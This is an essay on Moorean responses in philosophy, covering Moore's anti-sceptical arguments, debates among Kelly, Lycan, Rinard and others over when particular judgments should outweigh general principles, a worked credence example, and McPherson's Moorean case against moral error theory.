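# Moorean responses and trusting particular judgments over general principles

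## What a Moorean response is

A Moorean response rejects an argument because its conclusion is too hard to believe. The premises look plausible and the conclusion follows from them, but the person responding infers that at least one premise must be false, even if nobody can say which one or why. The name comes from G. E. Moore (1873–1958), a Cambridge philosopher who answered sceptics about the external world in this way. Philosophers have since made the same move in ethics, where it bears on the wider question of whether people should trust their judgments about concrete cases more than the general principles meant to explain them.

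In a stock example from moral philosophy, a sheriff holds a prisoner he knows is innocent of a murder. A mob believes the prisoner is guilty and will riot, killing several people, unless the sheriff hangs him.

1. The right act is always the one with the best consequences.
2. Hanging the innocent man would have the best consequences.
3. So hanging the innocent man is the right act.

The argument is valid, which means that premise 1, premise 2 and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true. It is sound only if its premises are also true. As Nelson Goodman remarked in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s, an argument that conforms to the rules of deduction is valid even if its conclusion is false. Anyone who sees that this argument is valid has to give up at least one of the three claims, but logic does not determine which.

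A committed utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, may keep both premises and accept the hanging. Most people instead start from the judgment that the hanging would be wrong and infer that a premise is false. They may reject premise 1, or they may reject premise 2 because secrets of this kind get out and a town that learns of the hanging will stop trusting its courts. In its pure form, the Moorean response is to be confident that a premise is false without having a settled view about which one.

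A *verdict* is a judgment about one concrete case, real or imagined, such as the judgment that this hanging would be wrong. A *principle*, such as Premise 1, is a general claim meant to hold across many cases and to explain the verdicts on them. The *Moorean premise* is the highly credible claim that a person holds fixed when reading an argument backwards.

In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, the philosopher William Lycan points out that anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument can infer that at least one of its premises is false. A deductive proof therefore only gives us reason to compare the plausibility of its premises with that of the denial of its conclusion. His example comes from Moore's disputes with idealists such as J. M. E. McTaggart, who argued that time is unreal. If time is unreal, then Moore did not have his breakfast before his lunch. On Lycan's account, one of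 McTaggart's premises was that pastness and futurity are properties that events have singly, not relations between events. Lycan asks how anyone could be more certain of that premise than of the fact that Moore had breakfast before lunch.

Lycan adds that Moore need not even know what the idealist's premises are. The comparison alone doesn't support this, since nobody can weigh a claim against premises they have not heard. Lycan bases the further claim on philosophy's history. He thinks that purely philosophical premises have a poor record, and that one era's fundamental principles often look absurd to the next. He makes an exception for empirical science. Astronomers overturned the common-sense belief that the earth is flat and motionless, and on Lycan's reading Moore never held that common sense is beyond correction.

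### Moore's own uses

Moore gave his best-known lecture, *Proof of an External World* (Moore 1939), to the British Academy on 22 November 1939. Kant had called it a scandal that philosophers could not prove the existence of things outside us. Moore held up one hand and then the other, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that two human hands exist, and therefore that external things exist. He held that this was a rigorous proof because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise and did not merely believe it, and the conclusion followed from it. He compared it to proving that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each of them. He granted that he could not prove the premise, because he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming. But he argued that people can know things they cannot prove, and that he knew he had hands.

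Most commentators think that the proof fails. According to Louis Doulas's *Moore's Fourth Condition*, their usual objection is that any support Moore has for believing he has hands already depends on believing in an external world. Doulas found from Moore's unpublished papers that Moore knew this kind of fault well. In his Cambridge lectures of 1928–29 and 1938–39, Moore distinguished an "unimportant" way of begging the question, in which a premise repeats the conclusion, from an "important" one, in which nobody could know the premise without already knowing the conclusion. At the time, he thought a genuine proof had to avoid both. The 1939 lecture lists only the three conditions and leaves out the requirement that the premise be knowable independently of the conclusion.

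A Moorean response can work even if Moore's proof of the external world fails. The proof ought to give a doubter some reason to stop doubting, but a person who answers an argument in Moore's way only has to decide which of several conflicting claims to give up, and can draw on knowledge that would not move the doubter. Moore gives his clearest examples of such responses in two other pieces, both in his *Philosophical Papers*.

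In "Certainty", Moore considers the argument that he cannot be certain he is not dreaming, and so cannot know that he is standing up. He accepts the link between the two claims but observes that it "cuts both ways", since if he does know that he is standing up, it follows that he knows he is not dreaming. He and his opponent draw opposite conclusions from the same inconsistency, and Moore claims only that his argument is as good as his opponent's unless the opponent can give better reasons.

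"Four Forms of Scepticism" is bolder. Bertrand Russell had argued in *An Outline of Philosophy* (1927) that beliefs about the world beyond one's own experience fall short of complete certainty. It would follow that Moore does not know for certain that the thing in front of him is a pencil, or that another person is conscious. Moore traces this view to four assumptions:

1. He does not know such things immediately.
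2. They do not follow logically from anything that he does know immediately.
3. If both of those points hold, his belief rests on an argument from analogy or induction.
4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

Moore accepts the first three assumptions and is inclined to dispute the fourth. Yet he finds it more certain that he knows this is a pencil than that any one of the four is true, even the three he accepts, "let alone all four". To reject the argument, he only needs to be more certain that he knows this is a pencil than that all four assumptions are true, and a conjunction is usually much less credible than its parts. If someone had a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.9 in each of four independent assumptions, their credence in all four together would be about 0.66. Before they noticed the conflict, a claim they held at 0.8 would be less certain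 than each assumption but more certain than all four together.

Moore suspects that the fourth assumption is false, but his confidence about the pencil does not depend on showing that it is. He also goes beyond reporting how sure he feels, since he says that it would not be *rational* to be as certain of Russell's assumptions as of the pencil. He then asks how to decide which of the two it is rational to be most certain of, but does not answer. Later defenders, including Thomas Kelly with his norms of belief revision, have tried to answer the question.

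In the philosophy of religion, the move is also known as the "G. E. Moore shift", a name William Rowe gave it in 1979 when discussing his own argument from suffering to atheism. Rowe argued that some intense suffering serves no greater good, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful being would have prevented it, so no such being exists. A theist can instead start from the existence of God, keep the premise about what God would prevent, and conclude that no suffering is pointless. Rowe, himself an atheist, regarded this as the theist's best reply. The theist in this version does say which premise is false, but doesn't have to show independently what good any given suffering serves. The example is also a reason for caution about the move, because the theist's reasoning is as valid as Moore's. Whether it is as convincing depends on whether the existence of God is as credible as the existence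 of a pencil.

### Credibility and generality

A Moorean response relies on a claim's being credible, not on its being particular, though Moore's favourite examples (a hand, a pencil and a finger) can suggest otherwise. "It is wrong to torture children for fun" is general, since it covers an unlimited number of possible acts, and few verdicts are more credible. A verdict about a particular case can be much less certain. Suppose that a woman promised a dying friend to scatter his ashes on a distant island, and the journey now turns out to cost half her savings. Many people would hesitate over whether she may break the promise, and their verdict would make a poor Moorean premise.

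Timothy Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that the Moorean method requires holding some claims fixed against argument, but that these claims can be general or particular. He is replying to Kelly, who had tied the Moorean position to the claim that some particular judgments overrule general principles. Pickavance points out that many philosophers hold the law of non-contradiction fixed, just as Moore held fixed that he had hands. They keep the law even when they face the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be both true and false. His objection to Kelly seems right. He also argues that a sceptic can use the same method by holding fixed a very strict principle about knowledge. On his account, holding a claim fixed is a policy, joined to a prediction that no argument will undermine the claim, and a sceptic can adopt a policy as easily as anyone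 else. If the Moorean response instead rests on a comparison of credibility, the sceptic has a harder task, because she must actually have better reason to believe her principle than to believe that she knows she has hands.

Pickavance also doubts that anyone can distinguish particular claims from general ones. He tries several definitions of a claim "about a single case" and finds counterexamples to each. The difficulty is real, but he concedes that he has no argument that his list of definitions is complete. The distinction is also clear enough in the sheriff case and for premise 1.

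Credibility and generality do have one formal connection. A principle, together with the facts of a case, entails a verdict on it. Taking those facts as settled, nobody can coherently be surer of the principle than of the verdict it entails:

P(principle) ≤ P(verdict that the principle entails)

This can look like a quick proof that verdicts are safer than principles. It is no such thing, because in a conflict the verdict at issue is one that the principle *contradicts*. All that coherence then demands is

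P(principle) + P(contrary verdict) ≤ 1

A person with a credence of 0.9 that the hanging was wrong can have a credence of at most 0.1 in premise 1, and vice versa. Both positions are coherent, so no reason to side with verdicts in general follows from the probability calculus alone.

### The problem of the criterion and two kinds of particularism

A Moorean response deals with one argument at a time. Some philosophers have wanted a general policy, and the usual starting point is Roderick Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982). Chisholm asks what we know and how we are to decide whether we know. We need a method to sort good beliefs from bad ones. But to tell whether the method is any good, we have to check whether it picks out the good beliefs, and we can't do that unless we can already recognize them. Sorting apples doesn't raise this difficulty, because people already know how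 good and bad apples look and taste.

Chisholm describes three responses to the problem of the criterion. The sceptic holds that we can't identify what we know without a criterion of knowledge, and can't find a criterion without first identifying what we know, so we can do neither. The "methodist" starts with a criterion and judges particular beliefs by it, as Locke did when he required that credible beliefs derive from sense experience. The "particularist" starts with clear instances of knowledge and builds criteria to fit them. Chisholm sides with the particularists, and his models are Thomas Reid and Moore. He objects that the methodist's criterion is a sweeping generalization adopted for no stated reason, and that the empiricist criterion, as Hume applied it, ruled out nearly all the good beliefs along with the bad.

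Chisholm admits that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question," but Lycan denies that Moore begs any question. They disagree less than they seem to, because Lycan is defending a reply to one argument, and inviting a comparison of plausibility does not assume its result. Chisholm has no neutral way to recommend his position to a methodist, since he is defending a general order of procedure.

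Applied to ethics, *methodological particularism* is the policy of testing principles against verdicts and giving verdicts priority when the two conflict. *Methodism* is the opposite policy of starting from principles and using them to correct verdicts. Someone who refuses to hang the innocent man need not adopt either policy, since they may trust this verdict and distrust many others.

*Moral particularism*, a view associated with Jonathan Dancy, is a different doctrine from Chisholm's particularism, despite the similar name. Dancy holds that moral thought does not depend on moral principles. Chisholm's particularist tests principles against cases, hoping to find correct ones, and Chisholm himself expected adequate criteria of knowledge to be necessary truths. A moral philosopher can therefore favor verdicts about cases whenever they conflict with principles and still be a generalist, someone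 who thinks that moral thought depends on principles.

*Reflective equilibrium* lies between the two policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as a method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other in light of the relevant arguments and theories. Goodman described the procedure for logic, in which people amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls made it the leading method of moral philosophy. He began from "considered judgments", which people make when they are informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome. He allowed such judgments at every level of generality and treated even the firmest as only provisionally fixed. The method permits both readings of the sheriff argument, and its definition alone does not settle how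 much a verdict should weigh against an attractive principle.

The same choice comes up in *value extrapolation*, the attempt to work out what a person or group would value with better information and more reflection. Suppose someone is drawn to premise 1 and is also sure that the sheriff must not hang the innocent man. Extrapolating their values requires working out whether further reflection would lead them to give up the principle, the verdict or part of each. The answer depends on how much trust the principle and the verdict each deserve.

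## Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Someone who rejects the argument for hanging the innocent man, but cannot fault either premise, has to explain why the argument looks sound. It may be sound, or it may contain a flaw that this person has missed. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton University, sets out the second explanation in "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?" (2005), where he asks what rule of reasoning could make the Moorean response rational.

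Hidden flaws are common enough outside philosophy. A well-known classroom trick starts from two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero:

1. a² = ab, because a = b.
2. a² − b² = ab − b², subtracting b² from both sides.
3. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), factoring both sides.
4. a + b = b, dividing both sides by (a − b).
5. 2b = b, because a = b, and so 2 = 1.

A pupil who cannot find the mistake in a proof that 2 = 1 should still be sure that there is one. (The usual proof sets a equal to b and then divides by a − b, which is zero.) Failing to find a mistake is some evidence that none exists, but it is weak evidence if the reader often misses such mistakes. Philosophical arguments are usually harder to check than school algebra, so failing to find a flaw in one should count for even less. But few claims in ethics are as secure as the claim that 2 is not 1.

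Philosophers call the claims they protect in this way *Moorean facts*. David Lewis's "Elusive Knowledge" (1996) describes them as things "that we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument" against them, and gives the example that we know a lot. David Armstrong also counted it as a Moorean fact that inductive inference, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, is rational. Kit Fine wrote in 2001 of an "age of post-Moorean modesty", in which many philosophers take the plausibility of ordinary beliefs as reason enough to think something is wrong with the sceptic's arguments.

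Someone who holds such a claim fixed predicts that no argument will undermine it and also adopts a policy of judging any argument against it to be bad. A person could make the prediction without adopting the policy, by expecting every future argument to fail but still assessing each one. A long record of failed arguments might be enough to support the prediction, but to support the policy, a Moorean needs a norm of belief revision, which is a rule about which of several conflicting beliefs to give up.

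### The search for a norm

Lewis's description suggests that people should keep whatever they know better. But knowledge requires truth, and claims that contradict one another cannot all be true. If Moore knows that the thing in front of him is a pencil, then nobody knows all the premises of a valid argument that it isn't, so the conflicting claims cannot all be ranked by how well they are known. The norm then amounts to keeping what one knows, which is little help to someone who has just met a sceptical argument and is trying to work out whether she has that knowledge.

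On Lycan's reading of Moore, people should keep whichever claim is more plausible. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, asks what "plausible" means. If it means seeming more worthy of belief at first sight, the norm gives bad advice, because reflection sometimes reverses first impressions. For example, it seems obvious that there are more positive integers than even positive integers, and much less obvious that two sets have the same size exactly when their members can be paired off one to one. By that principle the two sets are the same size, because each positive integer can be paired with its double, and mathematicians keep the principle and give up the first impression. A Moorean could object that "more" has two senses, and that the first impression is still true in one of them, since the even numbers leave some integers out. But Kelly also rejects first-sight plausibility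 as a guide, and it is easy to think of other cases where it misleads.

Moore spoke of being more *certain*. If certainty is a feeling of confidence, what the norm requires depends on when people consult the feeling. If they go by their confidence before hearing the argument, no argument could ever correct someone who started out sure of a falsehood. They may also have had no earlier opinion of the premises, since hardly anyone has a view on whether pastness is a property that events have singly until someone like McTaggart raises the question. If they go by their confidence after hearing the argument, they satisfy the norm whatever they end up believing, even if they are sceptics who come away surer of their premises than of having hands.

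Certainty might instead mean how reasonable a belief is. People should then keep whichever claim is more reasonable to believe. This norm is correct but trivial. The sceptic accepts it too, because she thinks her premises are more reasonable. As Rinard points out, a Moorean who replies that common sense is more reasonable has only restated her view, without giving an independent reason for it.

Lycan thinks that the comparison needs no special criterion, because "I had my breakfast before I had lunch" is more plausible than McTaggart's premise by any reasonable standard. That seems right for this example, but it helps less in ethics, where people disagree about whether the verdict on the sheriff is more plausible than the principle that an act is right if it has the best consequences.

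### A worked example

Numbers can show what the comparison involves, though they can't say where the numbers should come from. As an illustration, suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 in each of three premises and 0.95 in a Moorean premise, and treats all four claims as independent. She then notices that they cannot all be true. Her credence that all three premises are true was 0.9³, or about 0.73, so her credence that all four claims were true was about 0.69. She has to remove that possibility and rescale what remains. If m is her starting credence in the Moorean premise and q is her starting credence in the premises taken together, the results are:

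P(Moorean premise | conflict) = m(1 − q) / (1 − mq)

P(all premises | conflict) = q(1 − m) / (1 − mq)

The table gives the results for these numbers, and for a second person whose credence in each premise is 0.99.

| | Premises at 0.9: before | After | Premises at 0.99: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorean premise | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| All three premises | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
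| Each single premise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The first person should make the Moorean response and the second should not, though both began equally sure of the Moorean premise. By the formulas, once the conflict comes to light, the Moorean premise is more credible than the argument's premises together exactly when m was greater than q. If m was 0.95 and the argument has three equally credible premises, the premises together are more credible only if each one's initial credibility was above about 0.983.

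The bottom row shows how someone can reasonably reject an argument without knowing where it goes wrong. The first person is 88 per cent sure that the argument has a false premise, yet she thinks each premise is more likely true than false. She can't say which premise is false, and given her credences, that is not a failing.

Frances's *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* contains an extreme case of the same pattern. The argument starts from the claim that anyone with less than one cent is not rich. If that is true, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich, and so on up to a trillion dollars. Each claim looks like common sense, but together they entail that anyone with less than a trillion dollars is not rich. Almost everybody rejects that conclusion, though philosophers have never agreed on which step fails. Frances concludes that philosophy can refute a commonsense claim,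 because at least one claim in the series must be false. So it cannot be right to hold fixed everything that common sense supports, and a Moorean has to pick out the most credible claims.

The calculation also assumes that the three premises are independent. If they all express one outlook, so that they are true or false together, their joint credence is about 0.9 rather than 0.73, and the credence in the Moorean premise falls to about 0.66. The starting credences are also incoherent, since m and q add up to more than 1, so the calculation describes someone who notices the contradiction only after assigning them.

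A more serious problem is that the 0.95 may already depend on the assumption that no good argument against the Moorean premise exists. Suppose the person's credence would be 0.97 if there were no good counterargument and 0.5 if there were one, and she thinks there is a 4 per cent chance of one. Her credence is then about 0.95. If she now meets a counterargument that is good by her own standards, she should drop to 0.5. If she used the 0.95 to dismiss the argument, she would be relying on an assumption she has just found to be false. Someone who formed her credence after hearing many clever arguments on the other side is in a better position, because she roughly expected to meet another one.

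### Kelly's case against the sceptic

Since none of the norms settles the dispute, Kelly looks at the method a sceptic has to use. A sceptical argument relies on a general principle about knowledge or evidence, for example that nobody knows something unless she can rule out every way of being wrong about it. That principle conflicts with an enormous number of verdicts about particular cases, such as that a woman looking at her hands knows she has them and that she knows her own name. Kelly ranks methods by how much weight they give verdicts relative to principles. If the weights are anything like equal, so many verdicts will outweigh one principle. The sceptic can keep her principle only if verdicts have no weight or almost none.

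Philosophers do not apply that standard elsewhere, and Kelly's best example is the reaction to Edmund Gettier. Many philosophers had thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge. Most philosophers gave up the theory because of a few cases like this, though Brian Weatherson has defended keeping it. Kelly also cites logical positivism, whose criterion of meaning ran into trouble because it counted plainly meaningful sentences as meaningless.

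The argument shows that philosophers are inconsistent if they let a few cases defeat a theory of knowledge but, without explaining the difference, let a sceptical principle defeat thousands of cases. But there might be a difference. Rinard describes two people who should let one principle overrule many of their verdicts.

The first commits the gambler's fallacy. Whenever a fair coin lands heads several times in a row, he judges that tails is more likely on the next toss. Then he learns that independent tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to land either way. This principle contradicts dozens of his judgments, and he should give them up. The second, whom Rinard calls Ordinary, has never thought about scepticism. He believes he is justified in being *certain* that there is a book on the table and that the sun will rise tomorrow. A philosopher describes an evil demon who makes people see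 books that aren't there, and Ordinary realizes that he cannot rule this out. Most epistemologists would tell him to keep believing that the book is there but to stop thinking that he is justified in being certain, in this and many similar cases.

In both examples one confusion has produced all the mistaken verdicts, so the number of verdicts adds little. It matters how many *independent* reasons there are for them. Rinard makes a related point about a villager who knows the outside world only from the stories of a traveller, Alice. A friend with an excellent record of detecting lies tells him that Alice has been lying. He should believe his friend, whether Alice told him one story or a thousand.

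These cases refute the rule that many verdicts always defeat one principle, but they don't show that the sceptic is right about knowledge. Once the gambler understands the principle, he can also see how he went wrong, which a person facing a sceptical argument may be unable to do. Rinard's sceptic thinks that people misapply the concept of knowledge just as Ordinary misapplied the concept of justified certainty, but she has to show this, not just suggest that it is possible.

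Pickavance objects to Kelly from another direction. He had argued that Moorean facts can be general, so that a sceptic can hold her own principle fixed. He adds that philosophers often do let principles overrule verdicts, and his example is the lottery paradox. Three claims are each very plausible:

1. I do not know that I will not win the lottery.
2. I know that I will not be able to afford a trip to France next summer.
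3. Competent deduction extends knowledge.

These claims conflict, because a person who knows she can't afford the trip could deduce that she won't win. Many philosophers keep the third claim, which is a general principle, and give up one of the others. If they give up the second, they must also give up knowing that they can't afford a trip to Italy, or an expensive bicycle, and so on without end. So a person who uses Moorean methods and keeps claims that most people find obvious can still end up radically revising what she thinks she knows.

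Pickavance nonetheless thinks that, even if their method is sound, sceptics will almost never win, because their principles are much less plausible than the claim that people know they have hands. If he is right, Kelly's argument about method can't replace a comparison of the particular claims in dispute. The argument still seems useful as a test of consistency, since a philosopher who lets an attractive principle overturn a firm judgment should be able to say why judgments about Gettier's cases deserved more weight.

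### Is the response dogmatic?

Socrates asked people to follow an argument where it leads, and the Moorean appears to refuse. Kelly (2008) replies to this charge in *Common Sense as Evidence*, where his main opponent is a figure he calls the Moderate. Some metaphysicians hold theories on which there are no tables or chairs. The Moderate agrees with Moore that there are wooden tables and that people know it, but thinks it improper to reject such a theory merely because it denies that there are tables.

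Kelly appeals to the requirement of total evidence, according to which people should base their beliefs on all their evidence. A detective whose evidence against Colonel Mustard would be enough to convict him on its own must still consider any evidence he has against Professor Plum. Kelly then assumes that whatever a person knows is part of her evidence. So someone who knows there are wooden tables should take this into account when she assesses a theory that denies it. If she set it aside to keep an open mind, she would be ignoring relevant evidence.

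The Moderate might allow that denying the existence of tables counts against the theory, but not decisively. Kelly thinks this concedes too much, because the same theory also denies the existence of mountains, islands and trains, and each denial counts further against it. These denials can be counted separately because beliefs about ordinary objects concern very different subjects and people arrive at them in different ways. Counting twenty-dollar bills and ten-dollar bills separately, however, would be double counting. This reply also answers some of Rinard's worry about verdicts with a common source, at least for tables. It is harder to use in ethics, where many verdicts might come from the same upbringing.

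Kelly's defence protects knowledge, but prejudice can feel like knowledge to the person who has it. He admits that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it, but adds that underestimating is also a mistake, which philosophers may be especially prone to make when they discuss scepticism. Avoiding both mistakes requires some way to tell which firm beliefs deserve protection, and Tristram McPherson has proposed indicators for this.

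Even knowing that something is true does not seem to justify ignoring all future evidence against it. Saul Kripke raised this puzzle in an unpublished lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a solution in 1973. In Kelly's version, someone tosses a fair coin many times, gets a normal mix of heads and tails, and comes to know that it is fair. She reasons that any evidence against its fairness must be misleading, since it would support a false conclusion. The coin then lands heads on a long run of further tosses, and she ignores the run because she has already decided that such evidence is misleading. This is plainly unreasonable, but it is hard to say where her reasoning fails.

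Harman answers that the new evidence destroys her knowledge. After the long run of heads, she no longer knows that the coin is fair, so she cannot infer that the run is misleading. Other evidence leaves knowledge intact. Kelly's family regularly received mail for a Frederick Jacobs, which was some evidence that a man of that name lived at their address. But Kelly still knew who lived in his own house, so he could reasonably dismiss the mail as misleading.

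So it matters whether a philosophical argument is more like the run of heads or the misdelivered mail. Kelly has a good reply to the Moderate, who grants that people still know there are tables after hearing the metaphysician's argument. He offers less to someone who suspects that the argument has destroyed that knowledge. In the credence example, the Moorean premise remains fairly credible when the opposing premises have a credence of 0.9, but loses much of its credibility when they have a credence of 0.99. A person would have to compare the Moorean premise with the opposing ones before she could know which case she was in.

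Barry Stroud, a critic of Moore whom Lycan discusses, gives an example against Moore. An apprentice detective investigating a duke's murder gets a list of everyone in the house from the duke's secretary, eliminates everyone except the butler, and announces that he knows the butler did it. The master detective points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't reply that he knows the butler did it, so the master must be wrong. Stroud thinks Moore is in the same position. On Harman's account, the apprentice goes wrong because the master has found a gap in his evidence that he can't fill. Whether Moore faces a comparable gap depends on whether people must rule out dreams and deceivers before they can know anything about pencils, and Moore is less certain of that premise than he is of the pencil.

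### Does it beg the question?

Kelly accepts that a metaphysician who denies that there are tables gains nothing from being told that there are. If she has already handed out a list of her theory's surprising consequences, it would be rude and pointless to read the list back to her as a refutation. But he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the items on the list are not evidence against her theory. That conclusion assumes that people have evidence against a theory only when they can properly offer it to the theory's defenders. If that were true, a sceptic who flatly insisted that nothing is evidence for anything would leave everyone in the room without evidence.

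Kelly compares debates with trials. A court may exclude a stolen document that proves the defendant's guilt, to discourage the police from stealing evidence. A person who only wants to know whether the defendant is guilty has no reason to ignore the document. Similarly, two people in a debate may agree to use only premises that both accept. If they disagree about nearly everything, they will share very few premises, and neither has any reason to think that the view that best fits those few is likely to be true. Each would do better to use everything she knows when she makes up her own mind.

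This separates what to believe from how to persuade. It also limits what a Moorean response can achieve. Someone who is sure that the sheriff must not hang the prisoner may be entitled to reject premise 1, but a committed utilitarian can use his own evidence in the same way. Kelly's defence doesn't tell a third person which of them to believe. If many thoughtful people weigh the same two claims and reach the opposite result, each of them has to take that into account as evidence.

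### Does support pass to the conclusion?

Crispin Wright's objection to Moore's proof concerns how justification passes from premises to conclusion. Blome-Tillmann explains it in *Solving the Moorean Puzzle* by distinguishing two principles. According to *closure*, if a person has a justified belief and competently deduces something from it, her belief in the conclusion is also justified. According to *transmission*, the deduction itself gives her a justification for the conclusion, possibly her first. Wright accepts closure but thinks transmission sometimes fails.

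Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees some striped animals and judges that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules. But painted mules would look the same from where she stands, so what she sees supports her belief that they are zebras only if she already has reason to think that the zoo doesn't paint its mules. She can't get that reason by deducing that they aren't painted mules, because she needed it to justify her belief that they are zebras. Wright thinks the same is true of Moore. Seeing his hands justifies him in believing that he has hands only if he is already justified in believing that he is not a handless brain in a vat whose experiences come from a machine.

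The zoo visitor has background knowledge about zoos, but it is hard to see what comparable knowledge could rule out being a brain in a vat. Wright answers that people have an "entitlement" to accept without evidence that they are not brains in vats, because their inquiries presuppose it. Duncan Pritchard replies that this may show only that rejecting scepticism is practical, which everybody already knew. Blome-Tillmann adds that transmission failure is hard to reconcile with two attractive principles: whatever a person knows is part of her evidence, and evidence supports whatever it entails. On these principles, if Moore knows he has hands, his evidence entails, and so supports, the claim that he is not a handless brain in a vat. Kelly relies on the first principle when he replies to the charge of dogmatism.

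James Pryor thinks that justification does pass from Moore's premise to his conclusion, but that the argument fails because it can't persuade a sceptic, whose doubts prevent her from rationally accepting the premise. Simion (2024), in *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence*, objects that on Pryor's own view these doubts are unjustified, and an unjustified doubt can't make it reasonable to resist good evidence. Having the doubts first doesn't make it reasonable either. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, a listener should suspend judgment, even if she heard one of them first and had already started to believe him. The same point counts against a Moorean who favours common sense only because she believed it before she heard any philosophy.

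Moorean responses do not depend on the proof, as Kelly also holds, but Wright's point is still useful in ethics. Suppose someone judges that the hanging would be wrong only because she already accepts a theory of rights that conflicts with premise 1. Her verdict then has only the support the theory gives it, so citing it against premise 1 adds nothing to her case. If she would judge the hanging wrong whatever theory she held, the verdict can count as a separate reason. Anyone who wants to use a verdict as a Moorean premise should therefore ask what her confidence in it depends on.

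### Why science can overturn common sense

Lycan and Kelly both let science correct common sense, and critics ask why philosophy can't do the same. Kelly replies that scientific theories can make surprising predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a strange theory a credence of 1 in 10,000. A certain observation has a 99 per cent chance of occurring if the theory is true and a one-in-a-million chance if it is false. If she makes the observation, her credence in the theory should rise to about 99 per cent, even though she started out thinking it was almost certainly false. A theory on which there are no chairs makes no such predictions, since its defenders expect the same experiences as everyone else.

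Rinard argues that the contrast is smaller than it looks. Special relativity implies that whether two events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, which conflicts with common sense. Under the neo-Lorentzian theory, one frame is objectively correct, so common sense about simultaneity survives. The two theories make all the same observable predictions, so no experiment could decide between them. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and the claim that simpler theories deserve more belief is a philosophical one. Rinard argues that if this claim can defeat common sense here, then an argument made up entirely of equally strong philosophical claims could defeat it elsewhere.

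This seems right as a claim about what is possible, and it counts against Lycan's view that no purely philosophical premise can ever compete with common sense. But Rinard is too quick to suggest that an argument succeeds if each of its premises is stronger than the belief it attacks. Three independent premises at 0.96 are each more credible than a Moorean premise at 0.95, but the probability that all three are true is only about 0.88, so the Moorean premise is still more credible than the three together. The preference for simplicity also has a long history of use in successful science, while McTaggart's premise about time does not. And the belief that simultaneity is absolute was probably never as secure as the belief that people have hands, a reply that Rinard acknowledges a defender of common sense might make.

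Rejecting an argument on Moorean grounds doesn't reveal its flaw, and Michael Williams complained that this makes Moore's reply unilluminating even if it works. Lycan agrees that it would be better to know what went wrong. He recommends Harman's project of collecting several attractive sceptical arguments, asking which premise of each is the best one to deny, and seeing what theory of knowledge the denials together suggest. In the sheriff case, a person would look for other arguments that lead from premise 1 to conclusions she can't accept. If they all rely on the assumption that only consequences matter, she has some reason to suspect that assumption in particular, and a start on finding a better principle.

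## Moorean arguments about morality

Moral error theory is the view that in making moral judgments, people try to state moral facts, but there are no such facts. If it is true, people who call an act wrong make the same kind of mistake as people who once called their neighbours witches, because both sincerely ascribe a property that nothing has. J. L. Mackie gave the theory its best-known defence in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), and Richard Joyce, Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer have since developed their own versions. According to most versions, moral judgments imply that there are reasons that hold whatever people want, but no such reasons exist. For example, someone who sees a child drowning would have such a reason if he had a reason to help even without caring about the child.

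An obvious reply is that some acts plainly are wrong. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, sets the reply out as an argument:

1. If error theory is true, torturing innocent children just for fun is not wrong.
2. Torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong.
3. So error theory is false.

This argument has the same structure as Moore's argument from his hands to the external world, though its second premise is general. McPherson admits this in a footnote and invites anyone who objects to substitute a claim about a particular act. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, borrows such a claim from the philosopher Noah Lemos, about a man who drowned his two-year-old nephew after a dispute over money with the boy's mother. The argument works equally well with a general or a particular premise, so its success would not show that verdicts about particular acts deserve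 more trust than principles.

Moore firmly believed in moral facts, but he never argued for them in this way. McPherson notes that Moore's list of common-sense truths in "A Defence of Common Sense" contains no moral claims, and thinks Moore may have understood the limits of his method better than some of his admirers.

Error theorists need not think that torture is morally permissible. An atheist denies both that God has forbidden pork and that God has permitted it, and an error theorist can likewise deny both that torture is wrong and that it is permissible. McPherson sometimes suspects that his own confidence about torture is really confidence that it is wrong *rather than* all right, or that it is wrong if anything is. Neither kind of confidence would count against error theory.

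### McPherson's five indicators

Moore left open how to decide which of two conflicting claims it is rational to be most certain of, and McPherson tries to supply an answer. People often have indirect evidence about how good their evidence is. Suppose two friends add up their shares of a restaurant bill and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept her total without looking for the other's mistake. McPherson thinks that good Moorean responses depend on indirect evidence of this kind. He compares the Moorean premise with the revisionary claim, meaning the claim that would overturn it, on five indicators:

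1. how confident people are in each;
2. how much support the revisionary claim has among people who have not studied philosophy;
3. how many beliefs, on how many subjects, people would have to change if they accepted the revisionary claim;
4. how well each claim fits with standard ways of knowing, such as perception, induction and science;
5. how vulnerable the Moorean premise is to debunking explanations, which are accounts of why people hold a belief that give reason to distrust it.

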